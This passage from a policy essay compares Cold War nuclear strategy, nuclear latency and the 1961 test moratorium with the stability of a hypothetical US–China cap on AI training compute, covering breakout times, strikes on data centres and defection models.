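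Launching missiles on warning of an attack works only if there is enough time. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. That left roughly 20 minutes to check the warning, reach the president and make a decision. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive too soon for these steps.

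Harold Brown, who became President Carter's defence secretary, saw launch on warning as a deterrent, because the Soviets would have less reason to attack American silos if the missiles might be gone by the time Soviet warheads landed. A directive under Reagan said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use it.

Opponents thought this put too much trust in the warning. William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued in 1979 that the sensors were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said the practice would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A witness recalled that Robert McNamara, an earlier defence secretary, had vowed never to adopt it, even if the United States had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles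 to be sure enough would survive.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live display. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Minuteman crews received preliminary launch warnings, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

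Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later described being woken at three in the morning by a call reporting that 250 missiles were on their way, followed by a second call that raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* places them in another false alarm, on 3 June 1980.

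The separate sensors worked as intended, and nobody launched a missile. The political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the same error could have been more dangerous if relations with Moscow had been tenser or a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time.

Launch on warning makes it harder for an enemy to destroy a country's missiles but easier for the country to start a war by mistake. Countries with survivable forces don't have to choose between these dangers, because they can wait to find out whether an attack is real. Wohlstetter welcomed a compromise for bombers, which, unlike missiles, could be called back safely. Bombers could take off on an unclear warning and would turn back unless ordered to continue.

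### Silos and data centres compared

Large data centres resemble silos in some ways that matter to an attacker, but differ in what a strike on them would achieve:

| | Missile silos | Large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fixed and known | Fixed and hard to hide |
| Value at one site | Up to ten warheads on an SS-18 | About $3 billion for 100,000 chips at 2025 prices |
| Use in retaliation | The missile can fire back within minutes | None directly |
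| What the victim loses | Part of its nuclear force | Computing power, but no nuclear weapons |
| Copies | Every missile has to be built separately | Trained models can be copied |
| Effect of a successful strike | Disarmament, if the other forces are vulnerable too | Delay |

A compute cap could make data centres easier to target. If chips have to sit in declared facilities, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each government would know where its rival's chips are. The number of sites would also matter, because a million chips at one site are a much easier target than a million spread across ten, even though both arrangements might comply with the cap.

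The five-for-one calculation, however, doesn't apply to attacks on data centres. Destroying silos helps the attacker because it removes weapons that the victim could have fired back. An attack on data centres leaves the victim's missiles and submarines intact, and they could destroy the attacker's data centres or cities the next day. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not end this mutual vulnerability.

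The effect on the index depends on how likely leaders think a nuclear war would be. Suppose losing its data centres would cost a country 20, while striking first would cost it 5 in sanctions and lost allies. Now add some chance that either country's strike leads to a nuclear war, which would cost both of them another 100:

| Chance that a strike leads to nuclear war | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Ratio for each side | Index |
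|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 2% | 7 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

These figures are invented, but they show that nuclear weapons protect data centres only if leaders believe that an attack could escalate out of control. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might expect to keep a strike limited, especially with conventional weapons or a cyberattack. Such options could make an attack more likely.

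The damage from a strike would also be less permanent. A country with a million chips split equally among ten sites could complete the 5×10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example in 15 days. If an attacker destroyed nine of the sites, the tenth could still complete the whole run in 145 days. Engineers also save copies of a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, during training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one small drive. If the strike came two-thirds of the way through the run and an up-to-date copy survived, the last site would need only 48 days to finish.

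Delaying a rival by 130 days could still decide a race. An attacker that needed 15 days to build the same system could finish first, while one that needed two years would gain little. Short breakout times therefore make delaying a rival more like disarming it, at least for an attacker that can protect its own data centres during those 15 days.

Because a trained model can be copied, an attacker also faces a deadline. A missile silo remains just as good a target from one month to the next, until its missile is fired. But once a model is complete and copies exist elsewhere, destroying the data centre that trained it may achieve very little, although the owner still needs chips to run it. An attacker that wants to prevent the system therefore has to act before training ends, and a shorter training run leaves less time to confirm that the run is real.

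The nuclear argument applies best to decisions made on uncertain warning. Vulnerability made governments consider launching missiles on a warning they could not fully check, and a negative response margin could make them break out or attack on similar evidence. Unlike a missile launch, a breakout can be stopped if the alarm proves false, because a government can halt a training run much as it can recall bombers. An attack on a data centre can't be undone, and governments may not be able to check a suspected training run as quickly as the 1979 alarm was checked.

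The motive for striking first might be different under a compute cap. The leaders in Kent's analysis attack because they expect to be attacked, and they lose nothing by waiting if no attack comes. A government under a compute cap could lose a great deal by waiting even if its rival never attacked, because the rival might complete a dominant AI system. Protecting both sides' data centres from attack would not remove that fear.

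Protecting and hiding forces, the nuclear remedy, is also harder to apply to AI. Wohlstetter noted that the smaller and more vulnerable the forces an arms agreement allows, the less a cheater has to hide to gain an advantage. Large survivable arsenals made a few secret missiles unimportant, and according to Kent, secret missiles could even be stabilising. Secret chips, by contrast, would shorten breakout time, and inspectors enforcing a cap would be looking for them.

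Hardened but declared data centres would avoid that problem, though they would also make it harder for other states to stop a breakout by force. Even in the nuclear case, governments had trouble accepting that a rival's safety could be good for them. Around 1985 a US government working group criticised one of Kent's arms control proposals because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviets to make their missiles less vulnerable. The group removed the criticism only after vigorous protest.

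## Nuclear latency: rearmament races and attacks on weapons programmes

Nuclear latency is the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly without yet having them. A compute cap that left the chips in place would put governments in a similar position with AI, since each would keep most of what it needed to build the prohibited system. Strategists have long argued about what would happen if the nuclear powers disarmed but could still rearm, but they have only reasoning to go on because the powers have never disarmed. There is historical evidence, however, about states that came close to building a first bomb, including which ones their rivals attacked and which they left alone.

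### Would the ability to rearm keep the peace?

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries could destroy their nuclear weapons and go on deterring one another with the ability to rebuild them. A state that secretly built and used a few bombs would know that its victim could build some too and retaliate. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, and it works like ordinary deterrence except that retaliation is delayed by weeks or months. He would also have allowed defences against missiles and bombers, so that a cheat with a handful of warheads could not count on any getting through.

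Ford (2010) complained that some supporters of disarmament had put off thinking about the possibility that one country might use everyone else's disarmament to become the only nuclear power. Ford still thought weaponless deterrence deserved consideration as a partial answer.

Thomas Schelling was much less hopeful in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), arguing that "having the bomb" depends on how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which has no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country like India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less to rebuild after disarming. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment, so Schelling expected any responsible government to hide some and to assume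 that others were doing the same.

When a major war looked likely, every former nuclear power would race to rearm. The winner might use its first bombs on its rivals' laboratories while it went on building more, or threaten to use them unless its rivals let inspectors or saboteurs in. It could also kill the enemy's leaders and demand surrender. Schelling noted that each government would regard all this as self-defence. He expected every crisis to be a nuclear crisis, with a dozen or so countries keeping "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to strike.

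The ability to rebuild nuclear weapons, which Schell saw as a deterrent, also makes possible the rearmament race that Schelling feared. If one side rearms, the other might do the same to restore the balance, or it might rush to build a weapon and use it on the first side's facilities. Which is more likely depends on whether a head start of a few weeks is enough to stop the other side from catching up. Schelling assumed that it often would be. But this is hard to reconcile with his example of plutonium hidden in a refrigerator, because a bomber can't target plutonium that inspectors can't find. Laboratories and skilled staff are easier targets, so a first strike might still work, but the government ordering it could not be sure. As a way out, Schelling suggested a crash agreement under which all sides would build small arsenals together, with the disarmament inspectors watching.

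The political scientist Charles Glaser shares Wohlstetter's worry that cheating matters more when the permitted forces are small. Suppose a country hides 20 warheads. If each side is allowed 1,000, the cheater has 2% more than its rival. If each is allowed 20, it has twice as many, and if each is allowed none, it has a monopoly. The rival might tolerate a two-to-one disadvantage if its own 20 warheads were on submarines at sea, since the cheater could not destroy them. If none were allowed, the rival would have nothing to retaliate with until it rebuilt.

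In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treated the ability to rearm as one of several problems that governments would have to settle before giving up their last weapons. Others were how inspectors would verify that no weapons remained, how to police civilian nuclear industry, and who would act against a violator when some of the most likely violators can veto action in the UN Security Council. O'Hanlon (2012) wanted any treaty to include clear rules for how major powers could rearm after a violation. Such rules might help, because a government that rearmed by an agreed procedure would look less like one preparing an attack, but they would have to work when trust was lowest.

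### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

In Schelling's account, governments race to rearm because war seems near. A preventive attack can happen even when there is no crisis, and Powell's 2006 article on shifts in power explains why. The numbers here are simplified for illustration.

Two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 60 to it (70 − 10). Its rival is building a weapon that will cut that chance to 30% next year. To head off an attack, the rival offers it a permanent share of 65. Both would do better under this deal than in a war now, since the rival would keep 35 instead of getting 20 (30 − 10). But once the rival has its weapon, it could get 60 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 35 and would leave the declining state at most 40. The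 declining state can foresee this, and it attacks now because war is worth 60 to it.

This is called a commitment problem. The rival may be sincere when it makes the offer, but nothing will force it to keep its promise later. In this example, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 points, which is the total the two sides would lose by fighting. The speed of the change therefore matters as well as its size. If the 40-point fall were spread evenly over four years, at 10 points a year, some deal could still hold each year.

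The rising state could solve the problem by giving up whatever is about to make it stronger, such as its uranium or the centrifuges that enrich it. Promising not to use them would be less effective.

In Debs and Monteiro's (2014) model, a state does not start building a weapon if its rival can see what it is doing and would rather fight than accept the shift in power. The threat of attack deters the state, so there is neither a programme nor a war. If the rival can't see clearly, the state may be tempted to build in secret, and the rival may attack a state that was building nothing, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

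A numerical example shows how much monitoring can help. Suppose a government would lose 20 units by launching an attack that is certain to work, and 50 if its rival built a new weapon. It should attack if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to be building one, so a government that starts with an estimate of 60% would attack. If inspectors would catch 80% of secret programmes and have reported nothing, the estimate should fall to 23%, and the government should hold back. If they would catch only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 55%, and the government would still attack.

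Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that works towards a weapon over time while another state gets imperfect information about its efforts and progress. The watching state tolerates a programme that seems far from success, because war is expensive and the programme might fail or stall. It attacks once it believes the weapon is close. Under a cap with a breakout time of weeks, every member with enough chips would always be close to breakout, and its rivals would have to guess its intentions.

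### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare, but they have happened repeatedly. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, countries have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Some of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons, so they offer little evidence about whether a nuclear programme can start a war.

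Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used statistics to look for the conditions that led states to attack nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. To have more cases to study, they counted strikes that states seriously considered as well as those they carried out. A history of violent conflict between the two countries, an autocratic government in the country with the programme, and clashing foreign policies were all strong predictors. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. They concluded that states will accept substantial harm to themselves if they think a particular country's bomb would be a serious threat.

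This result suggests that fear of retaliation might not protect data centres, but it comes from a small number of cases, and the retaliation was mostly conventional. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as did the Soviet Union in 1969, but neither went ahead.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq's scientists had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm order to build a bomb, and that Saddam Hussein gave that order after the attack, along with much more money and staff. The scientists switched from a reactor that foreign technicians and inspectors could watch to secret uranium enrichment, and a decade later they were close to being able to build a bomb. Inspectors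 discovered how far they had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The attack is often cited as a success because Iraq never got a bomb, but Dan Reiter and Richard Betts had questioned that view before her, as Kreps and Fuhrmann note in *Attacking the Atom*.

Israel's attack probably ended the reactor route to a bomb, though nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. But the attack also led Iraq to replace a visible programme with a hidden one, so it is hard to say that it delayed an Iraqi bomb.

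The Syrian case fits the optimists' view better. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Al Kibar, which American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Israel said nothing publicly at the time, which spared Syria's president from having to respond. Syria cleared the site and did not retaliate, and no one has shown that it restarted its programme. Syria had far fewer nuclear scientists than Iraq and depended more on foreign help, so losing one building set it back further.

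### Iran's breakout time

Governments tried to manage Iran's nuclear latency by measuring it. In nuclear policy, "breakout time" usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a weapon takes more time. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a US official briefing reporters on the 2015 deal acknowledged this and said that President Obama's minimum requirement was a one-year breakout time for ten years. Jon Wolfsthal, one of Obama's advisers, later explained that a year would be enough to organise an international response. The negotiators were trying to guarantee what would be called a response margin under a compute cap.

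The estimates changed as follows, according to The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026):

| Date | Time to make enough uranium for one bomb | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | Two to three months | White House |
| January 2016, with the deal in force | 12 months or more | White House |
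| March 2022 | As little as one week | State Department official |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time because Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98% and its centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to 6,104. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. It built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons.

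State Department officials thought that even if Iran complied with every limit in the deal again, its breakout time would not return to a full year, because it had learned to run better centrifuges.

Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month. A state that can make the uranium for a bomb in a week could finish between visits. In mid-June 2025, the head of US forces in the Middle East testified that Iran could make enough uranium for ten bombs in three weeks, CBS News reported.

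The one-week figure still made Iran seem closer to a bomb than it was. US intelligence thought Iran would need three to six months to make the uranium and build a weapon, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The Congressional Research Service points out that the breakout estimate assumed Iran would use its declared plants, whereas the US government had long thought it would use secret ones. A State Department official admitted that the one-year target had also been useful for "selling" the deal politically.

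Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early US assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Later estimates put the time Iran would need to build a weapon at nine months to a year, so the strikes had added about six months. US agencies had not changed that estimate by May 2026, even though the United States and Israel had begun a larger war on 28 February, two days after a round of indirect talks with Iran.

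As a result of the attacks, inspectors lost sight of the most sensitive parts of the programme. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, but they have never visited it. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks started. That could make about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer say how much is left or where it is.

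Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access to the bombed sites. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled them in November. In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That November, Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In the quarter before the board met that month, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 19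 November that Iran was "stonewalling" and that no technical obstacle remained. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

So the estimated time Iran would need is now longer, but other countries are much less able to tell whether it has started. The second change could easily reduce the response margin by more than the first increases it. If detection used to take two weeks and now takes eight months, the margin shrinks even if breakout takes six months longer.

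### Can latency deter an attack?

Iran's leaders had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect them. Scholars disagree about whether this works. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found in 2015 that states with nuclear latency were less likely to be targeted in military disputes. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argued that latency can deter if the state can make uranium or plutonium for a bomb, has a lot at stake, and has a programme that is not plainly meant to produce weapons. Mehta and Whitlark (2017) put more weight on the drawbacks, and argued that latency makes a state more likely to face coercion and pressure to stop.

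Both findings could be true, since a latent state may deter some opponents and alarm others. Statistical studies can't easily separate these effects, because latent states such as Japan and Germany are American allies that few countries would have attacked anyway. A hostile latent state in a long crisis is a better test.

Iran was such a state, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) examines how it used its position after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, thinks Iran arguably met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions. At first its latency seemed to help. American officials avoided some forms of pressure partly because they feared Iran would expand its programme in reply. In spring 2024 Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build a bomb if Israel crossed certain lines.

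Israel crossed most of those lines anyway. It crippled Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and in October 2024 destroyed Iran's best air defences. The threats then mostly stopped, just when Iran had most to fear, which suggests its leaders had come to think the threats were inviting an attack. Iran instead worked quietly on the skills needed to build a weapon. Israeli and American intelligence noticed, and this work became a key reason for Israel's attack in 2025.

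The attack was closer to prevention than preemption. Neither country's intelligence agencies believed that Iran's supreme leader had ordered a bomb, and Prime Minister Netanyahu said building one could take Iran "a year" or "a few months". But Brewer also points out that once a state is this close to a bomb, uncertainty about its intentions may no longer matter much to its enemies.

Deterrence failed partly because Israel probably doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and had intelligence good enough to expect warning if Iran tried. Israel also feared Iran's missiles and allies less than it once had. The Trump administration was willing to let Israel attack, whereas President Biden had urged it to leave the nuclear sites alone. Brewer sums up Iran's problem as conventional weakness combined with a programme advanced enough to worry its enemies but vulnerable enough to tempt them to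 attack. This is a good explanation, but it makes the case a poor guide to stronger countries, since it shows only that latency did not make up for the loss of Iran's other deterrents.

### How far the comparison reaches

A compute cap between the United States and China would apply to two countries that already have nuclear weapons, which none of the states whose programmes were bombed had. By Powell's logic, these weapons raise the cost of war, so it takes a larger power shift to justify an attack. In the earlier example, the combined cost was 20 and the shift was 40 points. If each side expected a war to cost it 60, the combined cost would be 120, and no shift could be large enough, because a chance of winning can't fall by more than 100 points. Leaders who thought an attack would stay limited would assume much lower costs, and the Iranian pattern would be more relevant to them.

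Schell's idea may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that rearms second can still deter the first, because a few surviving nuclear weapons are enough to destroy cities. But the second country to build a dominant AI system may gain much less if the first uses its lead to stay ahead, and a promise to resume training in reply would then deter nobody. If the lead turned out to be brief or of little use, as in Gan's model of a pause, the promise would be a stronger deterrent and the cap would be safer.

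A stock of 100,000 working chips would be harder to hide than nuclear material, but a better algorithm would be easier to hide. An algorithm that cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten would fit on a memory stick, and it would shorten breakout time as a hidden store of plutonium would. Countries also could not hand back their knowledge of the algorithm, just as Iran could not hand back its experience with better centrifuges. If members broke a cap for two years and then restored it, breakout time would be shorter than before, even if every chip went back under inspection.

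Iran's case also suggests that inspections carry a risk, since the information that reassures a rival can help it choose targets. Iran has complained to the IAEA about the confidentiality of what inspectors learn. Schelling raised a similar worry about proposals to store warheads under international supervision, because inspection would reveal their location. A country whose declared data centres had been bombed would have good reason to keep inspectors away from them, as Iran has done, or to rebuild in secret elsewhere, as Iraq did after Osirak.

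In March 2022, Iran was about a week from having the uranium for a bomb. It did not rush to build one, and Israel did not strike its nuclear sites until June 2025. This is the best evidence that governments can live with very short breakout times, even between bitter enemies. But Israel could wait because Iran would still have needed months to turn the uranium into a weapon, and Israel expected to notice if it tried. An AI developer may not face a similar delay. Once a training run ends, the prohibited system exists, and its owner may need only days to use it.

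## Resuming training first in a political crisis

A government that expects its rival to abandon a compute cap can act first without attacking anything. It can restart prohibited training, or quietly prepare to, so that it loses little time if the rival resumes training. The crisis that prompts this need not involve AI. Taiwan is the usual example, because the United States and China could plausibly fight over it and its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

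### From a blockade to a training run

Suppose both countries have kept to a cap for several years when Chinese ships start turning back vessels bound for Taiwan. Neither government plans to break the cap. But each expects cyberattacks, neither can count on getting new chips, and officials on both sides take precautions with the ones they have:

| Precaution | Innocent reason | What the rival may suspect |
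|---|---|---|
| Calling engineers home from abroad | The other side might arrest them | The government is assembling a breakout team |
| Regrouping scattered chips into one cluster | The armed forces need them to run permitted models | The cluster will train a prohibited model |
| Moving chips out of declared buildings | The buildings are easy targets | Inspectors will lose track of the chips |
| Postponing inspectors' visits | Inspectors might pass on the location of targets | Training has already started |

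Some of these precautions also prepare a country for a breakout. In the earlier example, a country with a million chips needed 60 days to prepare and 15 to train. If its precautions completed all the preparation, its breakout time would drop from 75 days to 15 while it still complied with the cap. A rival that needs 60 days to detect a breakout, decide and respond would go from having 15 days to spare to being 45 days short. The rival's own precautions would have the same effect on the first country.

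Each government then has to interpret what it sees. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a continuum of suspicious behaviour, from refusing one inspection to using an unverified model. They think an agreement's survival may depend on how well states handle these unclear cases. They also note that a government could hide chips by claiming to have lost them, but in a blockade, with trucks moving hardware at short notice, some chips might really go missing.

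Eventually an adviser in one capital argues that the rival may already have a 20-day head start. The leader can restart training openly, call it a precaution and promise to stop when the rival readmits inspectors. This is easier to order than an air strike, but it gives the rival its first clear evidence of a violation. Advisers there can then make the same argument with stronger evidence.

This sequence is hypothetical and could stop at several points. It might stop, for example, because a government close to war would want its chips for running the models it already has, to analyse intelligence or defend networks. A large training run would occupy those chips for weeks. Leaders who expected the fighting to start before the run ended might prefer not to resume training.

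### How much the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie ask when a state would profit from being the first to break an AI agreement. Their model has two states and four quantities:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state.
- Winning an AI race is worth W.
- The chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both is r.
- The chance that the first defector would win the race is p.

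Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The model assumes that the second state starts racing as soon as it detects the violation. The first defector can then expect W(1 − r)p, and the agreement is stable if

W(1 − r)p < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W, because they think states value dominance somewhat more than their present position, and 10% for r. The condition then holds if p is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning to gain by defecting, and Aarne and Petrie doubt it would get such odds against inspectors who detect violations quickly.

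The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56, though raising r to 33% brings it back to about 0.75. If r is high enough, defection isn't worthwhile even for a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold for r as 1/W, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5. They acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p in their main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

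Their condition compares defection with an agreement that is sure to last, which is what leaders doubt in a crisis. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance q that its rival is about to resume training, and that by resuming today it would be certain to go first. With W at 1.5 and r at 10%, its choices look like this:

| First defector's chance of winning | Value of going first | Value of going second | Going first is better if q is above |
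|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | Never |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 9% |

All three rows pass Aarne and Petrie's test, but in the last row, a government that sees a one-in-ten chance of its rival resuming training should resume first. The threshold comes from Schelling's game, with payoffs that now depend on who wins the race.

The first defector's chance of winning depends on how long its head start is relative to the breakout time. If inspectors take 20 days to notice a violation, the defector gains a 20-day head start, which is about a tenth of a 205-day breakout but longer than a 15-day one. Countries with similar AI capabilities also have more to gain from going first, because a secret programme puts one of them ahead at once. A country that is behind has to catch up first. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that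 has paused, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a more dangerous race makes the agreement safer, because a defector would expose itself to the danger too. But when Gan uses the pause scenario's own risk estimates, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather let a cheating follower advance alone than join in. The follower then has little to fear from getting caught, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Shared danger is therefore a doubtful safeguard, because it can discourage the retaliation that is supposed to deter cheating.

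Aarne and Petrie also compare two kinds of agreement, both built on a proposed security processor attached to each AI chip. In a verification agreement, the processor would prove to other states what the chip had computed, but any government could still withdraw. In a ruleset agreement, the chip itself would block prohibited work, and only the members together could change its rules.

Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable in most cases. A state that catches its rival cheating can immediately switch its own chips to prohibited work, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to 50%. The drawback is that a lot of computing power could enter the race overnight. A ruleset prevents states from leaving suddenly, but a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. Aarne and Petrie would favour a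 ruleset if a violation could be decisive within hours, before anyone could respond, though in 2025 they thought such violations implausible.

A ruleset also has an advantage in a sudden political crisis, because frightened leaders could regroup their chips but could not start a training run. But if they became convinced that the rival had unlocked its own chips, they could not respond by training, and sabotage or force might look like their only option.

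### The nuclear test moratorium

The best historical case of states resuming a forbidden activity in a crisis is the end of the nuclear test moratorium. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections, while diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a ban. According to The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011), the weapons establishments pushed hard from the beginning to resume testing.

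By the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western occupation rights in West Berlin. On 26 July he discussed nuclear testing with John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser. In the *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), McCloy admits that the United States knew of large explosions in the Soviet Union but could not tell whether they were nuclear tests. He said that Americans could not tolerate this uncertainty for long, and that the dispute over Berlin was making it worse.

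Khrushchev replied that his country's conscience was clear. He said that his weapon designers wanted to test and that their pressure had "especially intensified" because of Berlin, but that he had resisted it so far. But he had probably already decided to resume testing. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* describes a special Kremlin meeting that July at which he announced that tests would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whose memoirs date the meeting to 10 July, was the only person there to object openly. He argued that new tests would teach the designers little and would damage international security.

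Moscow announced its decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. More than 40 tests followed in about two months. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric tests took much longer. Kennedy announced preparations on 2 November, approved the series on 2 March 1962 and set its start for late April, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union had gained this lead by preparing in secret for many months while still observing the moratorium.

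American officials had not ruled out testing either. The U.S. Department of State's *August 1961* lists an 18 August memo from the chief American negotiator in Geneva to McCloy about a possible announcement that the United States would resume testing. Khrushchev had warned Kennedy that if the Americans tested, he would follow. In 1960 he had said that any country that broke the moratorium would force others "to take the same road". The near certainty of retaliation did not deter him from breaking it himself.

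American intelligence explained the Soviet decision in a secret estimate of 7 September, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (U.S. Department of State, 1961). Soviet designers had growing technical reasons to test, above all for missile defence. The West's firmness over Berlin had also "almost certainly" played a major role, because Khrushchev wanted a more forceful way to show strength. Earlier in the year, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to test first and take the blame. By July or August they could see that the United States had not decided to test, and they went ahead without that excuse.

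If the estimate is right, the Soviet Union resumed testing after it had become less worried that the United States was about to, so it was not acting preemptively, and more reassurance would probably not have stopped it. The analysts were guessing at a rival's motives within a week of the event, but Khrushchev also put Berlin near the centre of his explanations. In the *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he complains of Western mobilisation, of French tests during the moratorium and of having tested less than the West. He also cites Kennedy's order to resume as a reason for Soviet testing, although Kennedy gave it four days after the Soviet series began.

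A day earlier, according to the *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev had acknowledged more candidly that the tests made it harder for Kennedy to compromise over Berlin, since Kennedy's critics would now accuse him of giving in to threats. Under a compute cap, a government that restarted training to improve its position in a dispute could likewise make it harder for its rival to compromise without appearing to give in.

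The American response shows how much appearances mattered. At first the White House called its stockpile "wholly adequate", while members of Congress demanded new tests, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. Six months later, Kennedy conceded in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviet test series had not by itself given Moscow nuclear superiority. But he feared that another series might, and that deterrence would suffer if the Soviet Union "even appeared to surpass us".

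Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected the idea of pausing while staying ready to test, arguing that good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen. But when the Senate considered the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, his administration promised to keep the facilities needed to resume those tests promptly. A state under a compute cap might make a similar promise to reassure its own legislature, but its rival might see the facilities it kept as preparation for a breakout.

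The broken moratorium led to more testing on both sides but not to war, and the powers agreed on a partial test ban within two years. They had time to recover partly because test results take years to become weapons. Kennedy thought Soviet laboratories would spend two or three years analysing their results. A training run ends with a usable system, so a government that fell eight months behind might not get the same chance to catch up.

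### Mobilisation timetables in 1914

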